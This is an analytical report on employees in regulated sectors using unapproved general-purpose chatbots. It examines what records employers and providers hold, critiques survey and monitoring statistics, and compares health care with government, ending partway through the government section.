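# Unsanctioned employee use of general-purpose chatbots in regulated sectors, and what it hides from oversight

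## What counts as unsanctioned chatbot use, and who holds the record of it?

Unsanctioned use of an AI tool means using it for work in a way the employer has not approved, whether or not the employer has forbidden it. The tool is usually a general-purpose chatbot, one not built for a single profession or task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers, security companies and the press mostly call the practice "shadow AI". It occurs in all sorts of office work, but it particularly concerns hospitals, banks, law firms and public bodies because the law requires them to keep certain information confidential and to show afterwards who did what with it.

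Several public cases in the autumn of 2026 came from hospitals. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). In Europe, the researcher Júlia Keserű and colleagues interviewed more than 50 hospital employees, academics and patient advocates. They found clinicians entering identifiable patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini without their hospitals' formal approval, according to a Taiwanese news summary (商傳媒, 2026, *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂*).

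Definitions of shadow AI differ on a point that affects who gets counted. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) defines it as use without the IT department's "knowledge or approval". Approval is the more useful criterion, because an employer can know about a practice for months without assessing it. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators. Many of them knew that staff were using public chatbots, and some tolerated it until an approved tool arrived.

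### The older problem of shadow IT

The term "shadow AI" comes from "shadow IT", which means any hardware, software or other solution that employees use without the IT department's formal approval. (This definition closely follows the wording of the information-systems researchers Silic and Back, quoted in Canale and Soulis (2026), *Detecting Shadow AI*.) A ward that keeps its rota in somebody's private spreadsheet is using shadow IT. People adopt such tools to get their work done, rarely out of malice, and a review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT they have. Another study that Canale and Soulis cite followed 27 shadow systems after they were discovered. Organisations phased some out, replaced others and kept the rest under proper management.

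One of the Australian interviewees called shadow AI "just a new variant of the same problem", which seems right about motives. But a private spreadsheet is stored somewhere, and once someone finds it the organisation can decide what to do with it, whereas a chatbot used in a browser tab doesn't appear in any inventory of systems. Butler stresses a different contrast, that older unapproved tools mostly stored or transmitted data, while a chatbot generates content, draws inferences and shapes decisions, often with no record of how.

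Butler's contrast probably matters more for oversight. The chatbot's text can end up in the official file under the employee's name. A bad spreadsheet formula can also put a wrong number in a report, but an auditor can reopen the spreadsheet and check the formula. Repeating a prompt may produce a different answer, which is one reason Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues expect investigators to have trouble reconstructing what happened.

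### What makes a sector regulated

Employers in the regulated sectors covered here must keep some information confidential, keep records of their work, supervise the people who do it, and report certain incidents to a regulator or to the people affected. The details of these duties differ a great deal between a bank and a law firm, but an employer can hardly carry out any of them for work it does not know about.

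Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe this dependence for operators under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. Such regulation is based on the assumption that an organisation can identify its systems, observe risky activity through approved channels, reconstruct events after an incident and attribute decisions to particular roles. Staff who work through an outside chatbot weaken each part of that assumption without necessarily causing any visible harm, so an operator can look compliant but lack the evidence to prove it. The study doesn't cover hospitals or banks, and it relies on what senior people reported about their own organisations. Its reasoning still applies in those sectors, because an audit trail (records from which a third party can later reconstruct who did what, with which tool and on what information) serves the same purpose in a hospital as in a power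 company.

Public bodies face a further complication because, as Butler points out, legislators did not design freedom-of-information duties and statutory retention periods with outside AI platforms in mind.

### Four situations under one name

"Unsanctioned" covers four situations, and they differ in what the employee did wrong, if anything, and in what the employer can find out.

The plainest case of unsanctioned use is an employee using a chatbot that the employer has forbidden, either by name or through a ban on all public chatbots. All the Australian operators had blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, following government advice. It was the only system they all blocked, so using a different one could break the rules at one company and draw no objection at another.

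Unsanctioned use also includes using a personal account on a tool that the employer has approved only in its managed version. For example, a hospital might license ChatGPT for its staff while a doctor keeps using a private login. The doctor can truthfully say that the hospital allows ChatGPT, but the private account has a different contract, different settings and different access to logs, and very little on the screen would remind the doctor of this.

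Staff can also use an approved tool for an unapproved purpose. One Australian interviewee described staff using approved technology, and data they were entitled to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Another mentioned AI analysis that revealed what a colleague earned, although nobody had broken an access rule. The employer may well have logs in these cases, since everything happened inside its own systems, but those logs record permitted access to permitted data.

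Finally, an organisation may have no policy at all. Staff at several of the Australian companies were regularly using ChatGPT before management wrote any rules. Canale and Soulis report that only 37% of the organisations with data breaches that IBM studied in 2025 had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. An employee whose organisation has no policy has broken no rule about chatbots, but still has a duty of confidentiality.

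Surveys combine these situations in different ways. In their 2025 global survey, as Canale and Soulis describe it, the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about using AI in ways that contravene the organisation's policies. That wording leaves out anyone whose employer has no policy. Thomson Reuters, in the survey Butler uses, counted professionals who use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned. That count includes people at workplaces without a policy but misses those who use an approved tool for an unapproved purpose, and a respondent with a private login at a firm that licenses the same chatbot could reasonably answer either way. Microsoft and LinkedIn counted people who bring their own AI tools to work, some of whom may have had their employer's permission. Two surveys can therefore report very different percentages because they measure different behaviour.

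### Personal and managed accounts

How much of the chat record an employer can later recover depends mostly on the type of account. A personal account is one the employee controls, whether it is free or paid and whatever email address they used to open it. A managed account is part of the employer's workspace, and the employer's administrators control its settings and often its logs.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Administrators of a business account may access and control a member's account, including the content of conversations. A personal account opened with a work email address is still unmanaged, though OpenAI may tell the employer that it exists and share details such as the address. The policy does not extend that provision to the conversations.

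Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps records from personal and managed accounts for nearly the same periods, but who can ask for those records differs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumer accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers commercial ones. For both, a chat that the user deletes leaves the company's storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

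In *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, OpenAI offered workspace owners exports of time-stamped conversations and uploaded files to help customers in finance, health care, legal services and government meet logging and audit requirements. Anthropic gives its enterprise customers access to chats, uploaded files and login events.

However, buying the licences does not by itself create an archive. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the service covers Enterprise and Edu workspaces and keeps its logs for 30 days, so an employer that wants them for longer has to download them continuously. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* explains that only one person at an enterprise customer, the "Primary Owner", can switch on the equivalent service. Anthropic notes that the ordinary audit log identifies chats by number and omits their titles and contents,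 which the Primary Owner has to export separately. A hospital that never set any of this up could permanently lose a chat once a doctor deleted it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version of ChatGPT for verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Each can sign an individual business associate agreement, the contract that the US health privacy law HIPAA generally requires before an outside company handles patient information on a provider's behalf. Clinicians can sign up even if their hospital already has ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version with central administration. OpenAI tells them not to enter patient information unless an agreement is in place and they have the authority to sign it. A doctor in solo practice presumably has that authority, but a hospital employee may not. The employee's account counts as personal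 either way, because the employee controls it. Its contract is better than an ordinary personal account's, but the hospital's administrators still have no access to the conversations.

### Following one discharge letter

Suppose a hospital doctor is writing a discharge letter, the summary sent to a patient's family doctor after a stay, and the draft is too long. The doctor copies the draft, with the patient's name, diagnosis and medication, into a personal ChatGPT account, asks for a shorter version and pastes the answer into the hospital's system.

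An employee of Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, run by Washington State's Department of Social and Health Services, used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names, diagnoses and medication. The employee did so more than once, and the state wrote to the families of 12 patients, according to 葉 (2026) in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, which draws on the trade publication The HIPAA Journal. A similar incident at Western State Hospital affected four more patients.

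When a doctor opens a patient's file on a work computer, the hospital's access log records the user, the patient and the time. The entry looks like any other from that shift because the doctor was entitled to open the file. If the doctor then pastes text from the file into a chatbot, the hospital has little record of it beyond its network log unless it runs data-loss-prevention software, which searches for sensitive text leaving a computer or network. Some employers do run it, and one Australian operator counted over 1,300 alerts from such a system in a month.

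The browser sends the letter over an encrypted connection. Network equipment can typically log the destination, time and amount of traffic, but the letter is unreadable unless the hospital decrypts staff traffic for inspection. Canale and Soulis write that employees who pasted text into browser chatbots did so "where network controls could see it". That is fair for employers that inspect decrypted traffic, but others have little evidence beyond a visit to a website.

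The provider, by contrast, receives the whole letter. OpenAI's privacy policy lists prompts and uploaded files among the data the company collects, along with the account holder's name and contact details, the IP address, the date and time, and information about the device. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the conversation stays in the account until the doctor deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A "temporary chat" never appears in the saved history, though OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days. A file saved to the account's library remains there even after the doctor deletes the chat in which it was used. Even with the Mac app, uploaded files are stored in OpenAI's cloud and not on the computer, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, so a search of the hospital's machine might turn up nothing.

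Some copies last longer. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. A lawsuit can also override a user's deletion. The New York Times and other plaintiffs demanded that OpenAI retain consumer chats for their case. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them.

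Finally, the doctor pastes the shortened letter into the patient's file and signs it. The hospital now has a record of the final text, who signed it and when. If a drug is missing from the medication list, nobody reading the file can tell whether the chatbot or the doctor left it out, unless the system kept the earlier draft or the doctor left a note.

When a doctor uses a private phone, the hospital has no record of the middle of this sequence. The doctor photographs the screen, uploads the picture over a mobile connection and types the result into the file by hand, so nothing passes through the hospital's network. Several of the Australian interviewees worried about this when they considered bans, and one said of personal devices that "we can't see it at all". The provider still receives the letter, but from a different device and IP address. The phone also holds a photograph of a patient's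 record and may back it up to another company's cloud.

The table sets out who would normally hold each record, with a managed account for comparison.

| Record | Personal account, work computer | Personal account, private phone | Managed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the patient's file | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Connection to the chatbot | Provider; hospital, in its network log | Provider; mobile carrier | Provider; hospital, where it collects login records |
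| Text the doctor submitted | Doctor and provider; hospital only if it inspects traffic or the computer | Doctor and provider | Doctor and provider; hospital, if it has set up access or exports |
| Chatbot's answer | Doctor and provider; hospital only if it inspects traffic or the computer | Doctor and provider | Doctor and provider; hospital, if it has set up access or exports |
| Signed letter | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

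When an employee uses a personal account, the employee and the provider usually hold a record of the exchange, at least for some weeks. The hospital holds the opened file and the signed letter, with little or nothing to connect them to a chatbot.

After the two facilities in the Washington case found out about the chatbot use, they told the employees concerned to delete everything they had uploaded to ChatGPT and then delete their accounts. This makes sense as a way to protect patients, but the employer had to ask the employees to do it. Unless someone copied the chats first, the deletion also removed the best evidence of what the employees had entered. OpenAI states that neither the user nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat.

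The same department was in a stronger position when an employee misused its own client database. Washington DSHS cut off the employee's access, investigated what the employee had viewed and told clients which kinds of information this might include. The breach affected 8,600 people (HIPAA Journal, *Washington Dept. Health & Social Services Insider Breach Affects 8,600 Individuals*), and the department could investigate it in a system it ran itself. If an employee puts a dozen case summaries into a private chatbot account, the employer first has to learn that the chats exist, and then needs the employee's cooperation or a legal demand to the provider to see them.

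## How many employees use chatbots outside approved channels?

In four recent surveys, between 44% and 66% of respondents said they had used AI at work in ways their employer had not approved or did not allow. Data from software that monitors company computers gives lower figures. A calculation from Verizon's data gives about 30% of employees, and another company's data suggests roughly 10% in a given week. Much of the difference comes from what each source counts. Survey respondents report what they remember, often with no time limit, while monitoring software counts logins and prompts on machines the employer manages. All of these figures combine different industries.

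### What employees say in surveys

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), is probably also the most independent. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the work, but a University of Melbourne team designed the study, ran it and analysed the results. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, but its workplace findings are based on just over 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the school's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), so the answers are now about two years old.

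KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44% of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Over half avoided revealing when they had used AI, and most used free public tools rather than ones their employer provided.

KPMG treats the 44% who admitted breaking a policy as a measure of shadow AI, but the figure leaves out workplaces without a policy and includes people who broke the rules with their firm's own licensed chatbot. Oddly, fewer people (41%) said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Some may have been thinking of a general confidentiality rule, or the two questions may have gone to different groups.

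It is also unclear whether the 44% is a share of all employees or only of those who use AI at work. KPMG writes "of employees", while a Fast Company headline in KPMG's footnotes uses the phrase "workers using AI at work". Gillespie and colleagues found that 58% of employees use AI at work regularly. If only those people answered the question about policies, 44% of them would be about a quarter of all employees.

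BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft, surveyed 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), 49% said they use AI tools their employer has not approved. In answer to a separate question, 34% said they use the free version of a company-approved tool, which normally means a personal account and so is also unsanctioned. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, so the total share of unsanctioned users in this sample could be anywhere from 49% to 83%.

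Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 59% of more than 1,000 US employees surveyed by Cybernews, an online security publication, used AI tools their company had not formally approved. Only 10% of all respondents said their employer strictly prohibits such tools. Another 23% said there was no official policy, 16% did not know whether there was one, and 16% said the company actively encourages unapproved tools. Just over half had an approved AI tool. Many of the 59% therefore probably work at companies that have approved no AI tools, where using any chatbot counts as unapproved use. The figure was 93% among executives and senior managers, even though they are presumably best placed to get a tool approved.

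The highest figure comes from PagerDuty, which makes software for handling IT incidents. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that, among office workers who had ever used AI for their work, 66% had used AI tools at work even though they believed company policy did not allow it. The polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers in April 2026. All worked outside IT, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, in the United States, Britain, Australia or Japan.

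PagerDuty's test is stricter than Cybernews's, since respondents have to believe there is a rule against what they did. Its percentage is still higher, partly because it set no time limit, so a single lapse in 2023 counts as much as daily use. PagerDuty also left out people who had never used AI for work. It doesn't give the size of the remaining group, but the group must be large, because 88% of all 1,250 respondents had shared work-related information with public AI tools. If all of those people count as having used AI for work, the 66% corresponds to at least 58% of the whole sample.

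The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for the full sample and 6.2 for each country with 250 respondents. The figures of 63% for Britain and 70% for Australia (PagerDuty, 2026) are too close together to establish a national difference. The margins also don't account for who agrees to fill in an online questionnaire on AI. In this sample, 1,137 of the 1,250 people had used AI in their private lives.

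### What monitoring software records

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on security data from almost a hundred contributors, reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier. "Regularly" means accessing an AI platform at least once every 15 days, and the 45% includes both authorized and unauthorized use. The report also states that 67% of users access AI platforms through non-corporate accounts, down from 72%.

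Verizon doesn't give the number of employees or companies behind either the 45% or the 67%, though it prints the number of events beside neighbouring charts, such as 858,440 alerts about data going to generative AI tools. It says in its notes on method that data of this kind come from fewer sources than its data on security incidents. Verizon also found that, at the average company, more than 15% of users had installed AI browser extensions without authorisation, which is a more direct measure of unapproved tools.

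LayerX, a security company since bought by the internet company Akamai, makes software that runs inside employees' browsers and records which AI tools they visit and with which account. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses LayerX's data and reports that about 18% of employees wrote a prompt to an AI tool weekly, 30% monthly and 41% quarterly. The quarterly share is more than double the weekly share only because it covers a longer period, and a survey question without a time limit produces an even higher share.

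These numbers are hard to reconcile with BlackFog's survey, in which 86% of employees said they use AI at least weekly for work. Definitions explain some of the gap, since a respondent may count the AI features of a search engine or an email program, which LayerX doesn't count as prompts to an AI tool. BlackFog's respondents may also be unusually keen users, and some of their use happens on devices that LayerX doesn't monitor. Even so, 86% and 18% are too far apart to quote either as the share of employees who use AI every week.

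### Verizon's 45% as a worked example

Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), states in its opening summary that "employee use of unapproved 'shadow AI' tripled to 45%". This contradicts the report, where the 45% includes approved use. Later, the release correctly refers to frequent use of AI tools in general. The business news site Verdict followed the summary, reporting that the share of employees using shadow AI had jumped from 15% to 45% and that 67% "of these users" connect from non-corporate accounts.

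Multiplying the two percentages gives a better estimate of unsanctioned use. If 45% of employees are regular users and 67% of those users use non-corporate accounts, then about 30% of all employees do so (0.45 × 0.67). This first estimate is a third lower than the figure in the press release, but it is valid only if the 67% is a share of people.

LayerX is a likely source for Verizon's figures, though Verizon doesn't name one. Verizon lists LayerX among its contributors, and Verizon's figures of 45% and 67% both appear in LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025). Verizon's figures for the previous year, 15% and 72%, also match LayerX's after rounding. In LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025), 14.5% of employees used AI tools weekly and 71.6% of requests came from personal accounts.

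LayerX variously describes its 67% as the share of AI usage that goes through personal accounts, the share of ChatGPT access that does, and the share of employees who use such accounts. These shares can be very different. Suppose nine of ten chatbot users each use a managed account ten times a month, and the tenth uses a personal account 180 times. Two-thirds of all use then goes through a personal account, but only one user in ten has one. The share of employees could also be higher than the share of use, if all ten switched between both kinds of account.

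Akamai reports that the average user has 36 AI conversations and the top 5% have at least 144 each, so the top 5% must account for at least a fifth of all conversations. If the 67% is a share of use, this unevenness could make the 30% much too high or much too low.

The tripling from 15% to 45% has a similar problem. LayerX's 14.5% refers to weekly use, whereas its 45% refers to employees who "actively use" AI, with no period given. Verizon's definition of once every 15 days should give a figure between weekly and monthly use, or between 18% and 30% in the latest LayerX data. Akamai counts only people who write prompts, which is stricter than counting visits to a website, and the customers behind the data may have changed. But if Verizon did take its figures from LayerX, some of the apparent tripling probably comes from comparing a short period with a longer one. Weekly use rose by about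 a quarter, from 14.5% in the earlier LayerX report to 18.2% in Akamai's.

### Reluctance to admit it, and use on private devices

People may keep quiet about breaking a rule, even in an anonymous questionnaire, but indirect questions can give researchers some idea of how many do. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and then about their peers'. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says that about 60% admitted to using AI, while their answers about other students put the figure at almost 90%. The most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers was four to five days. As KQED notes, the students could be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The study can't separate these explanations, so the true figure need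 not be close to 90%.

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive activity is without asking respondents about their peers. Researchers give half of the respondents a list of harmless activities and the other half the same list with the sensitive activity added. Everyone reports only how many items apply to them. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, the difference suggests that about 30% of people have done the sensitive activity, although nobody has admitted to it. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates. It revealed almost three times as many students cheating with AI as direct questions did, according to the summary quoted in The Cheat Sheet's *Research*. Respondents can find the format confusing and miscount.

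Both studies are about students, so their results can't be used to correct figures for employees. Tripling KPMG's 44%, for example, would give an impossible 132%. A nurse who has pasted patient records into ChatGPT has more to lose than a student, which could make under-reporting worse at work, but an office worker whose manager approves has little reason to hide anything. In the closest evidence from workplaces, three in five employees told Gillespie and colleagues they had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, more than the 44% who admitted to breaking policy themselves. However, many of them could be describing the same colleague.

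Monitoring software doesn't depend on employees answering honestly, but it only covers the devices it runs on. Half of PagerDuty's respondents had used a personal device to complete work with AI, and that use wouldn't appear in data from company computers. LayerX records activity in the browser, so it may also miss the use of separate desktop apps.

The software can also overcount. An employee who asks for a recipe through a personal account adds to the share of personal-account use just as much as one who pastes in a client's letter. The companies in the data have all bought a product for controlling this kind of activity, so they may have started with a worse problem than most, or they may have stricter controls. It is difficult to tell which effect is larger.

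### Sponsors and headlines

Most of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy. BlackFog and LayerX sell security software, and KPMG's paper ends with an advertisement for its own AI governance services. This doesn't make the data false, but it affects how the companies present them. LayerX, for example, treated both a low figure and a higher one as alarming. When it found that only about 15% of employees used AI weekly, it acknowledged that some readers might see no problem, but wrote "we see it as a gaping hole" because casual users may not know the risks. Later in 2025 it also presented a figure of 45% as alarming.

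Later accounts also tend to overstate survey percentages because they leave out who was counted. PagerDuty's website applies its 66% to all office professionals, although the figure covers only people who had used AI for work. *Intentionally hide using AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, describes the same result as workers "secretly" using banned tools, but in many cases someone else at work evidently knew. PagerDuty found that 53% of the people who broke the rules had received informal feedback about it and 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning.

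The headline of Underhill (2025), *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns*, is a more extreme case. LayerX did write that 77% of employees paste data into AI tools, but it also found that only 45% of employees use such tools, so the 77% must refer to AI users, or about 35% of all employees. LayerX adds that 22% of those who paste data include personal or payment card information, or about 8% of all employees. That may be too low for what the headline describes, since company secrets include other kinds of data, but LayerX's findings don't come close to supporting 77%.

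### The range and the trend

| Source | Who is in the data | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, with the exact figure from KPMG | About 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 2024–25 | Having used AI against the organisation's policies | 44% of employees, or possibly only of those who use AI |
| BlackFog, in IT Brief New Zealand | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with over 500 staff | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | 49% of respondents |
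| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | Over 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools the company has not formally approved | 59% of respondents |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers at large companies in four countries | Ever having used AI at work while believing policy did not allow it | 66% of those who had used AI for work |
| Verizon | Users of corporate devices, number not given | Accessing an AI platform at least every 15 days, approved or not | 45% of employees |
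| Verizon | Users of corporate devices, number not given | Reaching AI platforms through a non-corporate account | 67% of users |
| Akamai | Employees of LayerX's customers | Conversations under a personal identity | 47% of conversations |

The surveys suggest that roughly half of office workers at large companies, mostly in rich English-speaking countries, have used AI at work without approval at some point. The plausible range is from about a quarter, if KPMG's 44% applies only to AI users, to about 65%. Regular use of a personal account on a work computer is less common. Verizon's figures suggest up to 30% of employees do this over a fortnight, and LayerX's data suggest around 10% do in a given week. These figures exclude use on private phones, which nobody has measured well.

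The surveys' results rise from 44% in the winter of 2024–25 to 49% in early 2026 and 66% in April 2026, but they can't establish a trend because each company asked a different question of different people. A single survey repeated with the same wording would be better evidence of a trend than all of these together.

Monitoring data are more useful here because they come from one company's software. In LayerX's figures, the share of use going through personal accounts fell from 72% to 67% and then to 47%, while the share of employees using AI grew. Multiplying the share of employees who are weekly users by the share of use on personal accounts gives about 10% of employees in the earlier LayerX report and 9% in Akamai's. Like the calculation from Verizon's figures, this treats a share of use as a share of people, but the results give no sign of rapid growth.

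The improvement is somewhat smaller than the fall to 47% suggests. Akamai found that 14.4% of conversations under a corporate email address took place on a personal subscription. Adding those brings the unmanaged share to about 55%. Akamai's text could also mean 14.4% of all conversations, which would bring the share to 62%. Either figure would still be lower than in 2025.

The most likely explanation is that employees are using chatbots more and that most of the growth is in accounts their employers manage. However, LayerX's customers bought its software partly to restrict personal accounts. If their staff responded by using chatbots on their phones instead, the data would show the same decline.

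## How does such use differ between health care, finance, law and government?

The evidence is much better for health care than for the other sectors. About one in six American hospital staff, and a similar share of British family doctors, report using AI tools that their employer did not authorise or supply. The clearest numbers for government, law and accounting come from a single commercial survey, in which 34% of professionals overall and about 27% of those in government said they use unsanctioned tools. The evidence is thinnest for banks, because that survey leaves out most bank employees.

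### Health care

For its report *Shadow AI*, Wolters Kluwer surveyed 256 clinicians and 262 administrators online in December 2025, all full-time staff at American hospitals and health systems. Of the 518, 17% said they had used an AI tool that their organisation had not authorised, and a further 40% had come across one at work without using it. Wolters Kluwer adds the two groups together, and Fierce Healthcare used the total in its headline, *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, although 70% of that combined group had not used one.

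Administrators admitted to such use slightly more often than clinicians (19% versus 15%). With only about 250 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced that "one in 10" had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care, the most worrying figure in the survey, but did not say one in ten of whom. Fierce Healthcare took this to mean all respondents, or about 52 people. However, only about 38 clinicians in the sample had used an unauthorised tool for anything, so at least a dozen administrators would have to have used one for direct patient care. This is possible, since some administrators have clinical backgrounds. The figure would be about 26 people if it refers to clinicians only, which seems more plausible, or about nine if it refers only to those who had used an unauthorised tool.

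Respondents may also have disagreed about what "unauthorised" means. Perna (2026) reports in *Why ‘shadow AI’ is becoming a growing issue at health systems* that Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, includes tools that nobody has either forbidden or approved. A nurse at a hospital with no rules on AI tools might not think of ChatGPT as unauthorised and would then report no unauthorised use. Wolters Kluwer sells an AI product for clinicians and recommends such purpose-built tools as the remedy, so it has no obvious reason to understate the problem.

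Academic surveys of clinicians usually have more careful sampling, but they tend to cover which tools people use and not whether anybody approved them. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, surveyed 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in January 2025. A quarter had used generative AI in their clinical work, up from 20% when the team asked the same questions a year earlier. Of these users, 71% had used ChatGPT, or 17.5% of all the GPs surveyed. The respondents were members of a website for doctors, and the survey closed once about a thousand had answered, so the sample may not be typical of British GPs.

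Only 3% of these GPs said their employer had prohibited generative AI, and 11% said their employer had encouraged it, so most of the use probably took place where there was no rule either way. Employer approval is also an awkward test for this profession because 44% of the respondents were partners or principals, who generally own and run the practice. A partner who uses ChatGPT for a referral letter may also be the person who would have to approve it.

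Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* comes closer to measuring unsanctioned use because it separates tools by who supplied them. Of 2,108 GPs across the UK, 13% used only AI tools provided by their practice, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. So 15% used at least one tool they had obtained themselves. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* gives ChatGPT as an example of such a tool. Some practices may have approved the tools their doctors obtained, in which case 15% overestimates unsanctioned use. GPs in the Nuffield Trust focus groups suggested that some boards that plan local health services in England forbid all AI use, while others encourage pilots.

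### Why some health surveys find two-thirds

Other surveys of health workers give much higher figures, mostly because they count all AI use or reach an unusual group. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, found that 65% of 1,136 American nurses had used generative AI for a work task in the previous year. Carter did not separate approved from unapproved tools. Half of the nurses had received formal training on AI tools, so their employers may have approved much of this use.

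Some of the nurses' answers were also inconsistent. Of the 394 who said they had not used generative AI for work in the past year, 40 said in answer to another question that they used it for clinical tasks every week or every day. Carter points out that the second question had no time limit. That could explain the answers of nurses who tried a chatbot long ago, but hardly the answers of those who reported using one at least weekly. The nurses came from a commercial panel that did not verify their licences, and some may have answered without reading the questions carefully.

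The Royal College of Physicians' *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* (2026) reports that 69% of 305 UK physicians use "personal access" to tools like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to ask clinical questions. This wording is close to asking about personal accounts, so the figure is more relevant than most. But the college emailed the June 2025 survey to 18,808 members and fellows, and fewer than 2% of them answered this question. At least 541 physicians answered another of its questions. If the other 236 skipped this one because they don't use such tools, the share falls to 39%.

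A study at one hospital shows that the rate of unsanctioned AI use depends heavily on which tools are counted. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed the doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after inpatients at a large US teaching hospital, which had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 70 staff, 54 replied, and 36 of those (67%) used AI in their clinical work. Of these 36, 28 named OpenEvidence, a free service for American clinicians that draws its answers from medical journals. Only six named a general-purpose chatbot: four ChatGPT, one Copilot and one Gemini.

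Two-thirds of these respondents were using AI without their hospital's endorsement, but only 11% named a general-purpose chatbot. The 11% is a minimum, because the questionnaire let each person choose only one platform. Someone who used OpenEvidence every day and ChatGPT once a week would appear only under OpenEvidence.

The market research firm Black Book found that 58% of 136 front-line health workers had used generic AI tools for work in the past month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*. The examples given include Copilot, which many employers license, so this figure doesn't isolate unsanctioned use either.

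### What clinicians use chatbots for

Among the GPs who used generative AI, Blease and colleagues found that 35% used it to write documentation after appointments, 27% to suggest possible diagnoses, 24% for treatment options, 24% for referrals and 15% to summarise a patient's earlier records. The American hospital staff used AI mainly for clinical questions, such as the rare side effects of a drug. Of the 36 users in the survey by Bagla and colleagues, 32 asked it clinical questions and 31 used it to list possible diagnoses, though most said they used it in under a quarter of cases.

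Clinical tasks carry different risks. A clinician can ask about a drug's side effects without mentioning a patient, and the main risk is a wrong answer. Drafting a referral letter or summarizing a patient's records normally involves entering names, dates and diagnoses, which can breach confidentiality even if the chatbot's text has no errors. Surveys that report a single percentage for "clinical use" combine both kinds of task.

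Swedish physicians' own accounts give a better idea of what they enter. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers to open questions from 357 physicians who used AI at work, collected in the winter of 2023–24. They mainly described using ChatGPT, on personal accounts and private devices. One physician entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and asked for possible diagnoses. Another entered information from complicated radiology reports and had the chatbot turn it into letters that patients could understand.

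The study can't show how common such use is, because only physicians who already used AI could take part. The researchers had not planned to study unapproved tools. They noticed the pattern while coding the answers and then started the coding again. Respondents may have been more open as a result, since people who are not asked about rule-breaking have less reason to hide it.

The security company Netskope has published reports on hospital network traffic, based on anonymised data from its own platform. Turner writes in *Sensitive Health Data at Risk From AI Tools, Report Warns*, an account of one report, that health workers used ChatGPT and Gemini more than any other AI applications, often through personal accounts. In a newer report, Netskope found that the use of personal AI applications in health care had fallen over the past year as organisations took steps to curb it, according to TechTarget's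 *As genAI usage increases, health data exposure concerns rise*. The decline matches the one in LayerX's cross-industry data, and neither dataset covers private phones.

### Government

The best available figure on unsanctioned use in government comes from Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026. Across the whole sample, 34% said they use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned. Butler, who works for Thomson Reuters, puts the share among government professionals at about 27%.

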